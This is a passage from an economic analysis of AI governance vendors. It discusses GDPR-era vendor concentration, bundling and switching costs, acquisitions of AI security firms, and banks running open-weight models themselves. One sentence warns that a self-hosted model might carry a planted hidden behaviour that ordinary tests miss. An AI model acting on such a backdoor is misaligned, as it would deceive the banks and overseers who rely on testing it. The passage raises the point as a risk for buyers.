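Small vendors can also lose business even when their own costs don't change, because nervous customers drop them first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured this among companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

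One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used about 15% fewer suppliers. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. The index is 2,500 for four equal companies (4 × 25²), 5,200 for one company with 70% and three with 10% each, and 10,000 for a monopoly.

| Type of supplier | Change in HHI after 1 week | Change in HHI after 27 weeks | Leader at the start | How often the leader won, after 1 week |
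|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% | | |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% | Google | 98.9% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% | Google | 74.3% |
| Visitor statistics | +5.8% | −0.2% | Google | 93.5% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% | Facebook | 87.2% |
| Privacy compliance | +4.9% | +56.5% | TrustArc | 25.0% |

The last column covers sites that had used both the leader and a rival and then dropped one. In advertising, these sites almost always kept Google.

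The overall HHI rose only from 146 to 171. It was still very low because sites used about 14 suppliers each and the index was calculated as if all suppliers were in one market. By the end of the year it had returned to its earlier level. Regulators had issued very few fines by then, so sites may have become less worried about enforcement. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, remained more concentrated. The long-run figures are less reliable, however, because the market was also changing for other reasons.

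Bank compliance officers probably reason much like the people who run these websites. An officer who approves a vendor that then loses customers' data will have to defend the choice, which is easier if the vendor is well known. But a website can drop an advertising supplier in minutes and add it back later, while a bank that rejects an AI start-up may not look at it again for years. The effect on AI vendors could therefore be smaller at first but last longer.

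Privacy compliance tools are the products most similar to AI governance platforms, and websites' use of them more than doubled in 27 weeks. The category also became much more concentrated, but the measured increase may be too high because it leaves out newcomers that the researchers hadn't classified before the GDPR. TrustArc, the early leader, didn't benefit. In the few cases where a site had used both TrustArc and a rival and dropped one, it dropped TrustArc three times out of four in the first week.

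### Bundles, supplier lists and switching costs

A governance specialist also has to compete with software that its customers already own. Suppose the example bank thinks a specialist's platform is worth $12 per user per month and Microsoft's is worth $8. If the bank gets Microsoft's at no extra charge as part of a suite, it will choose the specialist only at a price below $4. At that price the specialist may not cover its costs, even though its product is better. The example is plausible because Agent 365 can cost very little in a bundle.

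Competition authorities can act against this, but slowly. Slack, the workplace chat company, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was tying its rival product Teams to Office. In September 2025, four years after Salesforce bought Slack, Microsoft gave binding commitments to sell Office without Teams at a lower price.

Approved-supplier lists have a similar effect. A bank may have to review a new vendor's security, finances and contract before buying from it. If that review costs the bank $40,000, and adding a product from an existing supplier costs $5,000, the new vendor's product is in effect $35,000 more expensive. That difference is hard to make up on a $60,000 governance tool. Buying through a cloud company's marketplace can simplify the contract, but the bank still has to assess the vendor.

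European financial law somewhat counteracts this. DORA requires banks to assess whether they depend too much on one supplier and to plan how they would leave a supplier of an important function. A bank that buys its AI assistant, cloud and governance software from one company would have more to explain to its supervisor.

Once the bank has chosen a vendor, the audit trail makes leaving more expensive. The bank has written alerts for that vendor's event names, connected its archive to that vendor's export and trained auditors to read the result. Suppose a rival's assistant would save the bank $200,000 a year, but rebuilding all this and testing the new system would cost $500,000. The bank would take two and a half years to recover that cost, and the rival may no longer be cheaper by then. Switching to a small vendor is also harder because it has fewer ready-made connections to security and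 compliance tools than Anthropic.

Open standards reduce this cost. The OpenTelemetry project, for example, is developing common names for the details of a model call. If every vendor used them, the bank's alerts would mostly keep working after a switch. Even without a shared standard, the bank can convert each vendor's entries into its own format as they arrive, so it needs only one new converter when it changes vendors.

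### Whether governance specialists survive

Larger companies have bought many of the specialists whose tools control AI while it runs. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI, SentinelOne to buy Prompt Security, Check Point to buy Lakera, CrowdStrike to buy Pangea and F5 to buy CalypsoAI. The backup company Veeam agreed to pay about $1.7 billion for Securiti AI, which sells tools for governing both data and AI.

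The specialists that sold weren't necessarily failing, since an offer of $1.7 billion will tempt founders even when their business is doing well. The hope of such an offer also encourages others to start companies. Customers may not lose anything if the new owner keeps the product working with competitors' AI. The danger is that the owner gradually makes it work best with its own products.

Most of the companies on this list mainly sell tools that block attacks or watch data, rather than the inventories and approval workflows that compliance staff use. Gartner's review site lists 54 products in that compliance market, including some from small specialists. The market could still be heavily concentrated, because Gartner's list doesn't show how much each company sells.

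Gartner first ranked these platforms in 2026, so its rankings can't yet show whether specialists are gaining or losing ground. A second ranking will help only a little, because a company can rank highly even when it is nearly out of money.

Specialists are independent of the AI vendors, an advantage that a large vendor can't easily copy. A bank may not want to buy an assistant and the software that checks its behaviour from the same company, and a specialist has no reason to favour one vendor's AI over another's. But Microsoft's Agent 365 also covers rival clouds and is cheaper, so the bank has to value the specialist's independence more than the money it would save with Microsoft.

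### Models that a firm runs itself

A buyer can avoid the large AI vendors by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and running it on its own machines. American companies are doing this with Chinese models, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor as examples, and attribute the trend to low cost, easy customisation and good performance (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

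Running its own model settles most questions of custody for the example bank. The prompts stay on servers it controls, no vendor can change the retention terms, and a lawsuit against the model's developer can't lead to a court order to preserve the bank's data. The model stays the same until the bank replaces it, so the bank could still rerun the Ohio refusal if the borrower sued four years later.

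But the bank still needs an audit trail, and without a vendor's bill to compare with the log, it loses an independent check. It has to test the model for security flaws and unfair decisions itself. It may not know what data the developer used for training, or whether someone planted a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests won't trigger. There may also be no company to examine, sue or ask for a SOC 2 report.

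The House chairs call the use of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agreed, a bank with government contracts might have to replace a model that had passed all the bank's own tests. An open-weight model from another country would avoid that problem, though the bank would still have to test it.

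Self-hosting also moves the fixed cost from the vendor to the buyer. Two servers with eight chips each, at $2.50 per chip per hour, would cost about $350,000 a year, and two engineers might cost another $400,000, for a total of about $750,000. A bank that spends $2.4 million a year on a vendor's tokens could save about $1.65 million, if the servers can handle the work and the open model is good enough. A clinic that spends $10,000 a year would pay about 75 times as much.

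Small buyers can still benefit indirectly. A start-up can build a product on an open model, run it in a certified cloud and sell it to clinics without depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Several companies can do this with the same model, so they would have to compete on price, service and assurance.

### What would settle the question

Assurance has fixed costs, and FedRAMP's were large enough to keep small vendors out. The GDPR studies provide good evidence that compliance rules can reduce entry and, at least for a while, push buyers towards the largest suppliers. Assurance could plausibly have the same effects in the AI market, but no study has shown that it does. Large AI vendors also have better-known products, more chips and more salespeople, and would probably lead the market even if certification were free.

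Separating these causes would require data on vendors' market shares by sector. If the three largest AI vendors received 90% of banks' AI spending and 88% of similar-sized retailers' AI spending, assurance could explain very little of their lead. If they received only 60% among retailers, it might explain much more, although banks and retailers also use AI for different work.

Entry rates would test the fixed-cost argument more directly. FedRAMP's reform lowered a barrier on known dates, so a researcher could compare the share of new certificates that went to companies with fewer than 200 employees before and after August 2026. The researcher should separately count vendors that rent a certified environment, since they could already enter the market before the reform. Counting certificates wouldn't be enough, because a certified vendor with no customers puts little pressure on prices. Federal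 contract records could show some of these vendors' sales, but agencies often buy software through resellers, so other sales would appear under the reseller's name.

The third measure is how often regulated customers switch vendors and how long it takes them. Anthropic's 2026 dispute over storing prompts gave many banks at once a reason to consider leaving. A survey could show which of them moved work to another vendor, and whether those that already kept logs in their own format moved sooner. If they did, a bank could make its vendors compete harder just by changing how it stores its records.
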